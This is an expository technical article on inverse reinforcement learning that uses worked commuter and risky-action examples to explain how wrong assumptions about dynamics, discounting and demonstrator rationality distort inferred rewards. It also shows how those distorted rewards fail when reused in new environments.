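# How wrong models of dynamics, discounting and human behaviour make learned rewards fail in new environments

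## How a reward is inferred from behaviour and reused elsewhere

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. The agent, called the demonstrator, may be a driver, an animal or a computer program. The inferred goal is expressed as a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, so that the behaviour makes sense as an attempt to collect a high total. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead derives behaviour from a given reward. Ng and Russell (2000) first stated the IRL problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists study a closely related problem called revealed preference.

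One reason to infer a reward from behaviour is that people often cannot write it down. Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A good driver trades off many things at once, and nobody can easily say how much weight each should get.

To infer a reward from a driver's behaviour, a learner has to make assumptions about how the car responds to the wheel, how much the driver cares about the next minute compared with the next second, and how reliably the driver picks the better option. An error in any of these assumptions can distort the inferred reward, but it may do no harm until someone uses the reward in a different environment.

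### A commute as a decision problem

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), a reward function R(s,a,s'), a discount factor γ, and a transition model P(s'|s,a), which gives the probability of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s.

A commuter starts the day at home. She can walk to the office, which is worth 6 to her, or go to the bus stop, which is worth nothing in itself. Two bus lines leave from the stop, and on either one she arrives on time with probability 0.8 and late with probability 0.2. Arriving on time by bus is worth 10, and arriving late is worth 0. The problem ends when she reaches the office.

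A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward; let hers be 0.9. The expected return of a policy is then

J(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ],

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. The value function V(s) is the same expected total counted from state s onwards. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the total from taking action a in s first and following the policy afterwards. A star marks the best achievable version, which satisfies

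Q\*(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s') + γ max over a' of Q\*(s',a') ].

The commuter's expected value at the stop is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The stop is one step from home, so discounting gives Q\*(home, stop) = 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The bus is the better choice because Q\*(home, walk) is only 6.

### Why infer a reward and not just copy the policy

Copying the commuter's policy is simpler than inferring her reward. The copy is the instruction "go to the bus stop", which works as long as the buses are reliable. If roadworks cut the chance of a punctual bus to 0.3, going to the stop is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and walking is still worth 6, but the copied policy is still to go to the stop. Anyone who knows her reward can redo the calculation with the new probability and walk instead.

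Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes in explaining why a self-driving car might learn one. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which experts drive on a closed test track and the learned controller has to drive on city streets. The track is the source environment, where the learner observes behaviour and infers the reward. The streets are the target environment, where someone optimises that reward afresh. The two environments may differ in their transition model, their discount factor, or both.

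Regret measures how badly this goes. Find the policy that is best in the target environment for the inferred reward, score it by the true reward, and subtract the score from the best achievable one:

regret = max over π of J(π) − J(π̂),

where J uses the true reward and π̂ is the policy that the inferred reward recommends. In the roadworks case, an inferred reward that still recommended the bus would have a regret of 6 − 2.7 = 3.3. Some authors divide by the gap between the best and the worst policy, so that 1 means the worst possible outcome. This would be a 1.

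The advantage that Ng and Russell saw in learning a reward rather than a policy is real, but it depends on what the demonstrations can reveal. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) generated random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, gave each method 100 demonstrations, and measured the worst regret over 1,000 transition models that the learner had never seen. When the training environments were uniformly diverse, a reward learned in one of them had a worst-case regret of 0.18, slightly worse than the 0.15 from copying the demonstrated behaviour in a single environment. Rewards learned from demonstrations across ten environments had a regret of about 0.03. A single policy trained to imitate robustly across environments reached 0.05, but it was less competitive on a more uneven set of environments.

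### Three models of how a reward becomes behaviour

To infer a reward from actions, a learner needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about the policy a demonstrator with a given reward would follow. Nearly all of the IRL literature uses one of three such models.

**Optimal.** The demonstrator takes only actions that maximise Q\*(s,a). This commuter goes to the stop every morning.

**Boltzmann-rational.** The demonstrator makes mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer:

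π(a|s) = exp(β Q\*(s,a)) / Σ over b of exp(β Q\*(s,b)).

The parameter β is usually called the temperature, even though a larger β means less randomness. With β = 1, the commuter goes to the stop on 77% of mornings, and with β = 5, on 99.8%.

**Soft-optimal**, also called maximum causal entropy. The demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness: at every step it collects R + αH, where H is the entropy of its action probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are) and α is a weight. The resulting policy has the same exponential form, with 1/α in place of β, but it uses a "soft" Q-function in which a smooth maximum replaces the hard one:

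Q_soft(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s') + γα log Σ over a' of exp(Q_soft(s',a')/α) ].

The second and third models are similar but predict different behaviour for the commuter when she has two equally good buses at the stop. The second bus adds nothing for a Boltzmann-rational commuter, but for a soft-optimal commuter with α = 1 it raises the value of being at the stop from 8 to 8 + log 2, about 8.69, because she can randomise between the buses. She therefore goes to the stop on 86% of mornings instead of 77%. A learner who assumes the wrong model will misjudge how much she likes the bus.

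None of the three models is a serious theory of human psychology. Skalse and Abate (2023) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have measured differences between human data and data generated from these models, and that no simple formula is likely to capture how people turn preferences into actions.

### Rewards that rank policies alike

Even with a perfect behavioural model, different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Three kinds of change to a reward matter for what follows.

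Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

Potential shaping picks any function Φ of states, the potential, and adds a term to each transition:

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Along any path the added terms cancel in pairs: the γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, which depends only on the starting state. The terms cancel under any transition model, but only if the formula uses the same γ that discounts the rewards. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced the idea and showed that, apart from scaling, shaping is the only change certain to preserve the optimal policy when nothing is known about the MDP.

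If the transition model is known and fixed, there is more freedom. Next-state redistribution (S'-redistribution in the papers) moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same:

E[R'(s,a,s')] = E[R(s,a,s')] for every s and a, with s' drawn from P(·|s,a).

Redistribution can also change the reward of an impossible transition by any amount. The expected reward depends on the transition model P, so a redistribution that leaves it unchanged under one model generally changes it under another.

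Skalse and Abate proved that this list is complete (Theorem 2.6). For a fixed transition model and discount factor, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, next-state redistribution and positive scaling. The "if" half follows from the cancellation argument and the linearity of expectations. The "only if" half uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each transition, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy makes that transition. Two such sums that put every policy in the same order can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. The changes that add the same constant to every policy's return are exactly the combinations of shaping and redistribution.

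The commuter example shows how shaped and redistributed versions of her reward behave when something changes. In the shaped version, Φ(stop) = 10 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, so going to the stop now earns 9, a punctual bus earns 0 and a late one earns −10. In the redistributed version, a bus ride earns 8 whether or not it is late. Walking is worth 6 throughout, and the table gives the value of going to the stop.

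| Reward used | Source: γ = 0.9, buses 80% punctual | γ = 0.5, buses 80% punctual | γ = 0.9, buses 30% punctual |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 7.2 (bus) | 4 (walk) | 2.7 (walk) |
| Shaped | 7.2 (bus) | 8 (bus) | 2.7 (walk) |
| Redistributed | 7.2 (bus) | 4 (walk) | 7.2 (bus) |

No one could distinguish the three rewards in the source environment. The shaped reward still works after the roadworks but fails when the discount factor changes, while the redistributed reward fails after the roadworks but still works under the new discount factor.

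Many papers write rewards as r(s,a), with no dependence on the next state. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any reward R(s,a,s') can be converted to this form by averaging over next states, but the two are equivalent only under the transition model used for the average. The "8 for any bus ride" reward is that average. If the true reward has the form r(s,a), redistribution alone changes nothing. But shaping then depends on the transition model, because it takes the form r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), where the expectation uses the source environment's transition probabilities. If those probabilities change, the added terms no longer cancel.

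### Three causes of a bad transferred policy

Suppose someone infers a reward, optimises it in a new environment and gets a poor policy. There are three quite different explanations.

The learner may have had too little data. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the log of the ratio of bus mornings to walking mornings estimates the gap in Q\*, whose true value is 1.2. If the learner watches the commuter for ten days and sees seven bus rides, its estimate is log(7/3), or about 0.85. Observing more mornings will correct this error.

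Several rewards may fit the behaviour equally well under a correct model, and observing more mornings does not resolve this ambiguity. The amount of ambiguity depends on the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate show in their longer paper that a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, so any reward that fits the behaviour ranks policies correctly in the source environment. An optimal policy determines the reward less precisely. If the commuter always takes the bus, a learner who already knows that walking is worth 6 and lateness 0 can infer only that a punctual arrival is worth more than 8.33.

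Even the smaller ambiguity is a problem in a new environment. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid on which a move to the right lands the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. They construct two rewards that both favour going right on this grid, but one of them favours going left if the moves become reliable.

Watching the demonstrator in more than one environment can remove this ambiguity. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which the behaviour of experts who share a reward but face different dynamics identifies that reward up to an additive constant, which one expert in one environment cannot do. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) replaces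 the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the transition models are, and also finds conditions under which a single expert suffices for small changes in dynamics. Hao and colleagues instead pick one candidate reward by convention, fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy. This makes the estimation problem well defined, but the transferred policy is right only if the convention holds, at least approximately, for the demonstrator's actual reward.

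Villin and colleagues give a bound that separates these first two causes. For a learner that chooses which environments to watch demonstrations in, regret in a new environment is at most the sum of two terms. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The other reflects aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the source environments reveal, so more demonstrations from those environments do not reduce it. The bound assumes that the demonstrator is soft-optimal with a known temperature. When that assumption fails, there is a further error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal.

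That further error belongs to the third cause, misspecification: the learner's model is wrong. Skalse and Abate define it as follows. Let g be the process that actually turns a reward into behaviour, and let f be the process that the learner assumes. With unlimited data, a learner observing a demonstrator with true reward R settles on some reward R̂ for which

f(R̂) = g(R).

The model is misspecified if f and g differ; otherwise, the only remaining problem is ambiguity. Both f and g contain a transition model, a discount factor and a rule for choosing actions, and f can be wrong in any of the three. Even mild errors in the transition model or discount factor can badly distort the inferred reward.

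Misspecification can rule out the true reward, whereas ambiguity leaves it among the candidates. Suppose a learner has the correct values for walking (6) and lateness (0), and the correct β and γ, but wrongly assumes that the buses are always punctual. The true value of a punctual arrival is 10, but with that value the learner predicts that the commuter will be at the stop on 95% of mornings, and she is there on only 77%. The learner therefore settles on 8, which fits her behaviour perfectly, and every further morning of data increases its confidence in that value.

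## Why a wrong model can fit the behaviour perfectly

The learner who wrongly believed that the buses always run on time still found a reward that fitted the commuter's behaviour perfectly. In general, if a demonstrator is soft-optimal, then for any discount factor and transition model the learner assumes, there is a family of rewards that reproduces the observed behaviour exactly.

### Reading a reward off choice probabilities

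Take a demonstrator who is soft-optimal at temperature 1 and whose reward has the form r(s,a). Her policy is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)),

where

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a)V(s') and V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)).

The sum in Q runs over next states and the sum in V over actions. V is the soft value of a state, and subtracting it makes the action probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives

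r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a)V(s').

A learner that watches a person for long enough can estimate her policy π to any accuracy by counting how often she takes each action, but it never observes V.

Now let the learner assume a discount factor γ̂ and a transition model P̂, either of which may be wrong, and let it pick any function V̂ of states at all. Put these into the same formula:

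r̂(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V̂(s) − γ̂ Σ P̂(s'|s,a)V̂(s').

What behaviour does this reward predict? Plan with it under the assumed γ̂ and P̂, and try V̂ as the value function. Planning adds back the future term that the formula subtracted, so Q̂(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V̂(s). The soft value of state s is then

log Σ exp(Q̂(s,a)) = V̂(s) + log Σ π(a|s) = V̂(s),

because the probabilities sum to 1. So V̂ solves the learner's planning equation, and when γ̂ is below 1 that equation has only one solution. The predicted policy is exp(Q̂ − V̂), which is π.

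This is the first theorem in Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). They state it for a learner who knows the true discount factor and transition probabilities, but the proof doesn't depend on either being true. It requires only a discount factor below 1, transition probabilities that sum to 1, and a policy that gives every action a positive probability, as a soft-optimal policy always does.

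Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With 20 states and 5 actions, a policy has 80 free numbers, since the five probabilities in each state must sum to 1. A reward has 100, and the extra 20 are the values V̂(s), one for each state. A learner who must also infer the transition model and the discount factor has another 1,901 unknowns but no additional observed choices to infer them from.

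The simplest member of the family sets V̂ to zero everywhere, which leaves r̂ = log π. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) calls this the trivial estimator, which always fits the behaviour but is not the true reward. For the commuter with one bus, it assigns −0.26 to going to the stop and −1.46 to walking, whatever the learner assumes about the buses or the commuter's patience.

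Some practical methods come close to this. Cao and colleagues point out that a common version of maximum-entropy IRL makes a trajectory's probability grow with the exponential of its total reward. This amounts to treating V as constant, as if the demonstrator never looked ahead. Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from those of a learned policy and takes the reward from the classifier's score. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) shows that with deterministic transitions and ideal training, this score equals log π, so it adds no information beyond the choice frequencies. Separating the score into present reward and future value requires further restrictions, such as a reward that depends only on the state.

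### What the wrong model leaves in the reward

Write PV for the expected value of the next state, Σ P(s'|s,a)V(s'). Subtract the true reward from the inferred one. The log π terms cancel, because both rewards produce the same policy, and what remains is V̂ − V − γ̂P̂V̂ + γPV. Adding and subtracting γPV̂ gives

r̂ − r = [(V̂ − V) − γP(V̂ − V)] + (γP − γ̂P̂)V̂.

The bracketed term is potential shaping in the source environment, with potential Φ = V − V̂. It uses the true γ and P, so it doesn't change how policies rank there. A learner with a perfect model would face the same ambiguity.

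The last term is the distortion, and it disappears if the learner's γ̂ and P̂ are both right. It is the difference between the future that actually follows an action and the future that the learner's model predicts, both valued by V̂. If the model overestimates the value of where an action leads, the learner infers a lower reward for that action to account for the demonstrator not taking it more often. If the model underestimates that value, the learner infers a higher reward.

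If only the discount factor is wrong, the distortion is (γ − γ̂)PV̂, so it is largest for actions with the highest expected future value. If only the transition model is wrong, the distortion is γ(P − P̂)V̂. This is zero for any action whose outcomes the model predicts correctly, or for which V̂ gives the same value to all the outcomes whose probabilities it gets wrong.

### A risky action and a goal worth 10

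A small example without discounting shows where the distortion ends up. An agent can take a safe action for a reward of 6, or a risky action that costs nothing and reaches a goal worth 10 half the time. If it misses, it gets nothing. The risky action is therefore worth 5 on average. A soft-optimal demonstrator at temperature 1 takes the safe action 73% of the time and the risky one 27%. (With no discounting the uniqueness argument above does not apply, but this problem ends within two steps, so working backwards from the end gives a unique answer.)

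The learner is given the correct values of the safe action, 6, and of a miss, 0, but it wrongly assumes that the risky action always succeeds. From the choice frequencies, it correctly infers that the risky action is worth 1 less than the safe one, or 5. It may then infer that the goal is worth 5, or that the goal is worth its true value of 10 and the risky action carries a penalty of 5, which doesn't actually exist. The demonstrator's choices fit both explanations equally well.

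The formula accounts for both. With the invented cost, V̂ equals V everywhere, so the bracket is zero and the whole error is distortion, which is 0.5 × 10 − 1 × 10 = −5. With a goal worth 5, the distortion on the risky action is 0.5 × 5 − 1 × 5 = −2.5. The bracket adds 2.5, which cancels the distortion, so the action's own reward is correctly zero and the error is in the goal's reward.

The table gives the value that a planner would assign to the risky action. The safe action is worth 6 throughout.

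| Reward used | Source, planner assumes certain success | Source, planner uses the correct odds | Target, success really is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: goal 10, no cost | 10 (risky) | 5 (safe) | 10 (risky) |
| Inferred: goal 5, no cost | 5 (safe) | 2.5 (safe) | 5 (safe) |
| Inferred: goal 10, cost 5 | 5 (safe) | 0 (safe) | 5 (safe) |

### Planning with the inferred reward

When the learner plans in the source environment with the same wrong model, the two errors cancel. It overestimates the chance of success and underestimates what success brings, so it correctly values the risky action at 5. The true reward would do worse here, because a planner that believed success was certain would take the risky action and get 5 on average when 6 was available. Anyone who tested rewards by planning with this model in the source environment would therefore prefer the wrong reward.

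Suppose someone notices the failures and corrects the odds in the source environment, but keeps the inferred reward. The risky action then looks worth 2.5 or 0, depending on which reward the learner inferred. The shortfall from its true value of 5 is the distortion. The choice is still right, but only because the safe action is better even when the risky one is valued correctly.

Correcting the odds causes a loss if the safe action is worth 4. The demonstrator then takes the risky action 73% of the time. The learner again infers that the risky action is worth 5, and chooses it while using the mistaken odds. With the correct odds, the inferred reward makes the risky action worth only 2.5 or 0, so the planner switches to the safe action and loses 1. An engineer who corrects a simulator after using it to infer a reward can therefore make the resulting policy worse, unless they infer the reward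 again.

In a target environment where the risky action really does always succeed, that action is worth 10. The planner still values it at 5, so it takes the safe action worth 6 and gets 4 less than it could have.

The first and last columns of the table agree because the target environment matches the learner's wrong model of the source. By the derivation above, a soft-optimal planner with r̂ would behave in the target just as the demonstrator did in the source. It would play safe 73% of the time, even though the alternative has a certain outcome in the target and was a coin toss in the source.

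For a general target with discount factor γ' and transition model P', the same algebra applies. Take out the part of r̂ − r that is potential shaping in the target, and the remaining error is

(γ'P' − γP)(V̂ − V) + (γP − γ̂P̂)V̂.

The term with V̂ − V is shaping that cancelled in the source environment but does not cancel in the new one. It comes from ambiguity about the reward, so it can also affect a learner with a correct model. The rest of the expression is the distortion, which stays the same in the new environment.

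How the total divides between distortion and ambiguity depends on V̂. In the target where success is certain, the total for the risky action is always −5. With the invented cost, all of it is distortion. With the goal worth 5, each term contributes −2.5. With r̂ = log π, all of it is ambiguity, so that reward would still lose 4 despite having no distortion. Zero distortion therefore guarantees a good policy only in the source, once someone corrects the model.

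The two terms vanish or offset each other for some changes of environment. *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2015) derives conditions under which predictions about a new environment hold even though the reward behind them remains uncertain.

A better estimation method does not remove the distortion. Hao and colleagues write reward transfer as two equations, one for each environment, and errors from the source environment affect the target equation only through the inferred reward. Solving the equations jointly makes the answer less sensitive to estimation error in the source. But with unlimited data, the joint method and the ordinary two-step method give the same answer, so a wrong discount factor for the source would distort the results of both.

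### The same result in econometrics

Economists reached this problem before machine learning researchers did, through models of dynamic discrete choice, which describe people who choose repeatedly among a few options, such as workers considering job offers. In these models, a person always takes the best option, but her tastes shift a little each period in ways an outsider cannot see. If the shifts follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice, her decisions look random to the outsider and have the soft-optimal probabilities. Kang proves that, with shifts of unit scale and mean zero, this is the same model as soft-optimal behaviour at temperature 1. Results about what we can infer from choices therefore carry over from one field to the other.

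Economists also want to apply the preferences they infer to new environments. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car market, where taxes on new cars have long been among the highest in the world. Past tax changes were too small to show what a large cut would do, so the economists inferred drivers' preferences under the existing tax and calculated how the market would respond to other rates. Each new tax rate is a target environment, and the forecast for it can be wrong if the preferences were inferred using a wrong assumption about how drivers value the future.

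John Rust, who co-wrote the survey, proved in a 1994 handbook chapter, *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes*, that choices alone do not determine the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord (2020) cite this result to explain why empirical researchers usually fix its value in advance. In another 1994 chapter, *Estimation of dynamic structural models, problems and prospects*, Rust warned that the problem could raise serious doubts about the credibility of policy analysis based on such models.

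Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that if we assume a discount factor, a distribution for the unseen shifts in a person's tastes, and how much she values one reference option now and in the future, then exactly one set of payoffs for the other options fits her choices. If we change any of these assumptions, a different set of payoffs fits equally well.

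Their proof constructs the payoffs from the choice probabilities, which give the difference in total value between each option and the reference option. Subtracting the part that comes from the future, computed with the assumed discount factor, leaves the difference in immediate payoff. This works for any discount factor, so every discount factor fits the data equally well. The same is true of the distribution of taste shifts, which serves as the behavioural model here.

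In the extreme case, the learner assumes a discount factor of zero. Magnac and Thesmar credit Charles Manski with observing that a model of someone who never looks ahead can match any model of someone who does. This learner would infer that the commuter gets a reward of 7.2 for going to the bus stop, as if she enjoyed standing there. The true reward for that step is zero, and the 7.2 is the discounted value of the ride, 0.9 × 8. The inferred reward would still lead her to the stop after the roadworks. If the correct discount factor of 0.9 were restored in the original environment, the planner would count the ride twice and value the trip at 14.4.

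### What can expose the error

So far the learner has been free to give any reward to any action in any state. Econometricians usually restrict this freedom by fixing the reward of one action in every state, for instance at zero. Kang shows that this restriction makes the reward unique if the transition model and discount factor are known.

A unique reward can still be wrong. If the discount factor is wrong, fixing the reward of one action per state selects a single V̂, which the formula turns into a single distorted reward. The same is true of the risky action. A learner certain that the goal is worth 10 must infer a false penalty of 5 for the action, and one certain that the action has no penalty must conclude that the goal is worth 5. The fixed rewards may themselves be wrong, and Rawat and Rust warn that the model then still fits perfectly, but its predictions for a new environment may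 fail.

Stronger restrictions on the reward can reveal the error. A learner that assumes both that the goal is worth 10 and that the risky action carries no penalty will predict that the demonstrator takes that action 98% of the time. She takes it 27% of the time, so some part of the model must be wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which part.

Magnac and Thesmar use such a restriction to recover the discount factor. Suppose an economist knows of two situations in which choosing an option once, then returning to the reference option next period, brings the same gain. If the two situations lead to sufficiently different futures, any difference in how often people choose the option reflects how much they care about the future, and the discount factor follows from a linear equation. This works only if the gains are in fact equal. Abbring and Daljord add that such restrictions do not always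 single out one discount factor, but they do rule out some patterns of choice, so they can be tested against data. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) note that, until recently, most results showing that payoffs can be recovered assumed that everything else in the model was known.

A learner can also check its model against records of what happens after each action. If about 50 of 100 risky attempts miss, it can reject a model in which the action always succeeds, even though that model fits the choices perfectly. Magnac and Thesmar rely on such records when they treat the transition model as known. They also assume that people's expectations match the true probabilities.

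That assumption matters because the demonstrator chooses according to what she believes will happen. The P in the formula is therefore her own transition model, which counting outcomes does not reveal. Rawat and Rust describe a study that recovered professional tennis players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. The researchers could do this because they took the reward as known (1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it). They also had to restrict the form of the beliefs.

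## Wrong transition models: the learner's errors and the demonstrator's false beliefs

A learner's transition model can differ from the demonstrator's because the learner is wrong about the environment, as in the examples so far, or because the demonstrator is. The demonstrator's choices alone do not show which of them is wrong, but the two cases need opposite corrections.

### A demonstrator who overrates her chances

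In the earlier example, the safe action is worth 6, and the risky action reaches a goal worth 10 half the time and otherwise brings nothing. This time the learner knows the true odds, but the demonstrator believes the risky action succeeds 90% of the time. She values it at 9 instead of 5, and if she is soft-optimal at temperature 1, she takes it 95% of the time.

The learner correctly infers from her choices that she values the risky action at 9, which is 3 more than the safe one. If it also assumes that she knows the odds, it concludes that the goal is worth 18 to her, since 0.5 × 18 = 9. In the source environment, a planner with this reward and the correct odds repeats her mistake by taking the risky action, which yields 5 on average, when the safe one would yield 6.

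Suppose that in the target environment the risky action always succeeds and the alternative is worth 12. The planner values the goal at 18, so it takes the risky action and gets 10 instead of 12. A learner that was certain the goal is worth 10 would make the same choice. It would explain her choices by a bonus of 4 for taking the risky action, as if she enjoyed gambling, and would therefore value that action at 14 in the target.

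When the goal's value is the only unknown, the error follows a simple rule:

inferred value = true value × (success rate she believes in) / (success rate the learner assumes).

Here the inferred value is 10 × 0.9/0.5 = 18. For the earlier learner, which assumed success was certain when the demonstrator knew the chance was 50%, it is 10 × 0.5/1 = 5. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so a learner that shares the demonstrator's false belief infers the correct value.

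### Which model to correct

The learner would see the same choices, and infer the same 18, if the demonstrator were right about the 90% and the learner wrongly assumed 50%. In both cases the learner should use 90% to interpret her choices, but the rate it should use for planning depends on who was wrong. The table shows what the planner does in the source environment, and what it loses, under three policies an engineer might adopt.

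| Success rate used | Inferred goal | True rate 0.9 (learner was wrong) | True rate 0.5 (demonstrator was wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for inference and planning | 18 | risky, no loss | risky, loses 1 |
| 0.9 for inference and planning | 10 | risky, no loss | risky, loses 1 |
| 0.9 for inference, 0.5 for planning | 10 | safe, loses 3 | safe, no loss |

If the learner's model was wrong, the learner should adopt the demonstrator's model for everything. If the demonstrator's model was wrong, the learner should keep its own model for planning but stop assuming that she shares it.

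Better data about the environment corrects the learner's errors but not the demonstrator's. By counting outcomes, an engineer can tell which case applies, but not what the demonstrator believes. An engineer who uses the carefully measured 0.5 in both steps will again infer 18.

False beliefs also distort inferences about real decisions. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes work by Aguirregabiria and Magesan on competing firms, whose transition models include the likely behaviour of rivals. The two researchers found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased. Assuming unbiased beliefs made the estimated effect of competition substantially too small.

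*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) tests the problem with simulated demonstrators who underestimate the chance that a move won't go as intended. The error in the inferred reward grew with the error in their beliefs, but the gap between their behaviour and what the learner's model predicted was a better predictor of the reward error. This makes sense because a false belief can mislead the learner only by changing the demonstrator's choices.

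### Copying an expert whose environment works differently

A learner may also misread demonstrations because the expert's environment differs from its own. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from demonstrations on another car with different technical characteristics. The learner knows its own transition model T_L but not the expert's, T_E, so it interprets the demonstrations using T_L. The two environments share the true reward, the discount factor and the starting distribution. The expert knows her own environment and acts optimally in it.

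The learner receives the discounted share of time the expert spends in each state. Among all policies that would produce the same shares in the learner's own environment, it picks the most random one. That policy is soft-optimal for some reward, which the method also recovers.

Viano and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state. Reaching the same goal may take different actions in different environments, so a reward for a particular action should not carry over. They also show that a learner cannot in general match how often the expert takes each action in each state. To do so, it would have to follow the expert's policy exactly, but the same policy leads to different states under different dynamics. A state-only reward rules out the invented gambling bonus, but the learner then gets the value of the goal wrong instead.

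Their main theorem compares the policy that the learner gets from this expert with the one it would get from an expert in its own environment. Scored by the true reward in the learner's environment, the two differ by at most

γ·|R|max / (1−γ)² × d(T_L, T_E),

where |R|max is the largest absolute reward. To get the distance d, add up the absolute differences between the two models' next-state probabilities for each state and action, and take the largest total.

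The proof relies on the reward depending only on the state. A policy's return is then a weighted sum of its state visits, so a learner that matches the expert's visits earns the same return in its own environment as the expert does in hers. The gap is therefore the difference between the best possible returns in the two environments, which an existing result bounds.

The bound is weak when γ is close to 1. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the models disagree by one percentage point about which of two states follows an action, so d = 0.02. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 1.8 and returns run from −10 to 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 198 and returns run from −100 to 100, so it rules out almost no possible loss. Viano and colleagues suggest using the theorem to decide how accurate a simulator of the expert's environment needs to be. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 at γ = 0.99 would require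 d to be no larger than about 0.0005.

The theorem covers a policy learned directly in the learner's environment. If someone infers a reward under one transition model and then optimises it under another, the paper's bound is much looser, because it adds a term that grows with the square root of the distance and with 1/(1−γ)³. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and d = 0.02, the bound is about 418 even if the learner infers the reward with the expert's true model, although the returns of two policies can differ by at most 20. This bound therefore gives no assurance about small errors, and Skalse and Abate prove that no degree of transition error is safe in general.

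### Imitating bad luck

Viano and colleagues use a small example to show how the loss arises. From the starting state, a good action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and a bad action leads to one that gives −1. The good action never fails in the learner's environment, but in the expert's it fails 10% of the time and leads to the bad state.

The expert always takes the good action and ends up in the bad state 10% of the time. To match how often she visits each state, the learner has to take the bad action 10% of the time. Its loss is γ/(1−γ) × d, where d is 0.2. The paper cites this example as proof that the bound is tight, but the loss is smaller than the bound by a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. The example does confirm that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch.

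The loss here comes from copying how often the expert visits each state, not from the inferred reward, which still ranks the good state above the bad one. A planner that fully optimised that reward would always take the good action and lose nothing. But if the expert's good action fails more than half the time, she still takes it, because the bad action always leads to the bad state. She then ends up in the bad state more often than in the good one. The learner infers that she prefers the bad state, and a planner using that reward would get the worst possible result.

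Matching can also be impossible. If the expert's good action never fails but the learner's fails 20% of the time, the learner can reach the good state at most 80% of the time. Viano and colleagues test for such cases by writing the matching requirement as linear equations in the learner's action probabilities and using a rank condition to check whether the equations have a solution. They present the condition as necessary and sufficient, but it does not rule out solutions with negative probabilities. In this example, the equations are solved by taking the good action with probability 1.25 and the bad one with probability −0.25.

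Robots that learn from people often face this problem. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, points out that if a robot's motors differ enough from human muscles, no action may produce the movement the person made. One method it describes, by Cao and Sadigh, trains a model to recognise movements that the robot cannot make and discards the demonstrations that contain them.

### Training against an opponent

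The remedy that Viano and colleagues propose is to treat the expert's environment as a disturbed version of the learner's. They add an opponent that takes control with probability 1−α at each step and makes the worst available move. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Compute how often the player and opponent together would visit each state in the learner's environment.
2. Raise the reward of states that they visit less often than the expert did, and lower it for states that they visit more often.
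3. Find new policies for both sides under the adjusted reward, with the player soft-optimal and the opponent as harmful as possible.

At the end, the learner keeps the player's policy and discards the opponent. In the example with the 10% failure rate, setting α = 0.9 solves the problem. The opponent now accounts for the 10% of visits to the bad state, so the player always takes the good action. But when exact matching is possible, the robust method has a weaker general guarantee, with a larger bound than the standard method. The case for the robust method therefore rests on this example and on experiments.

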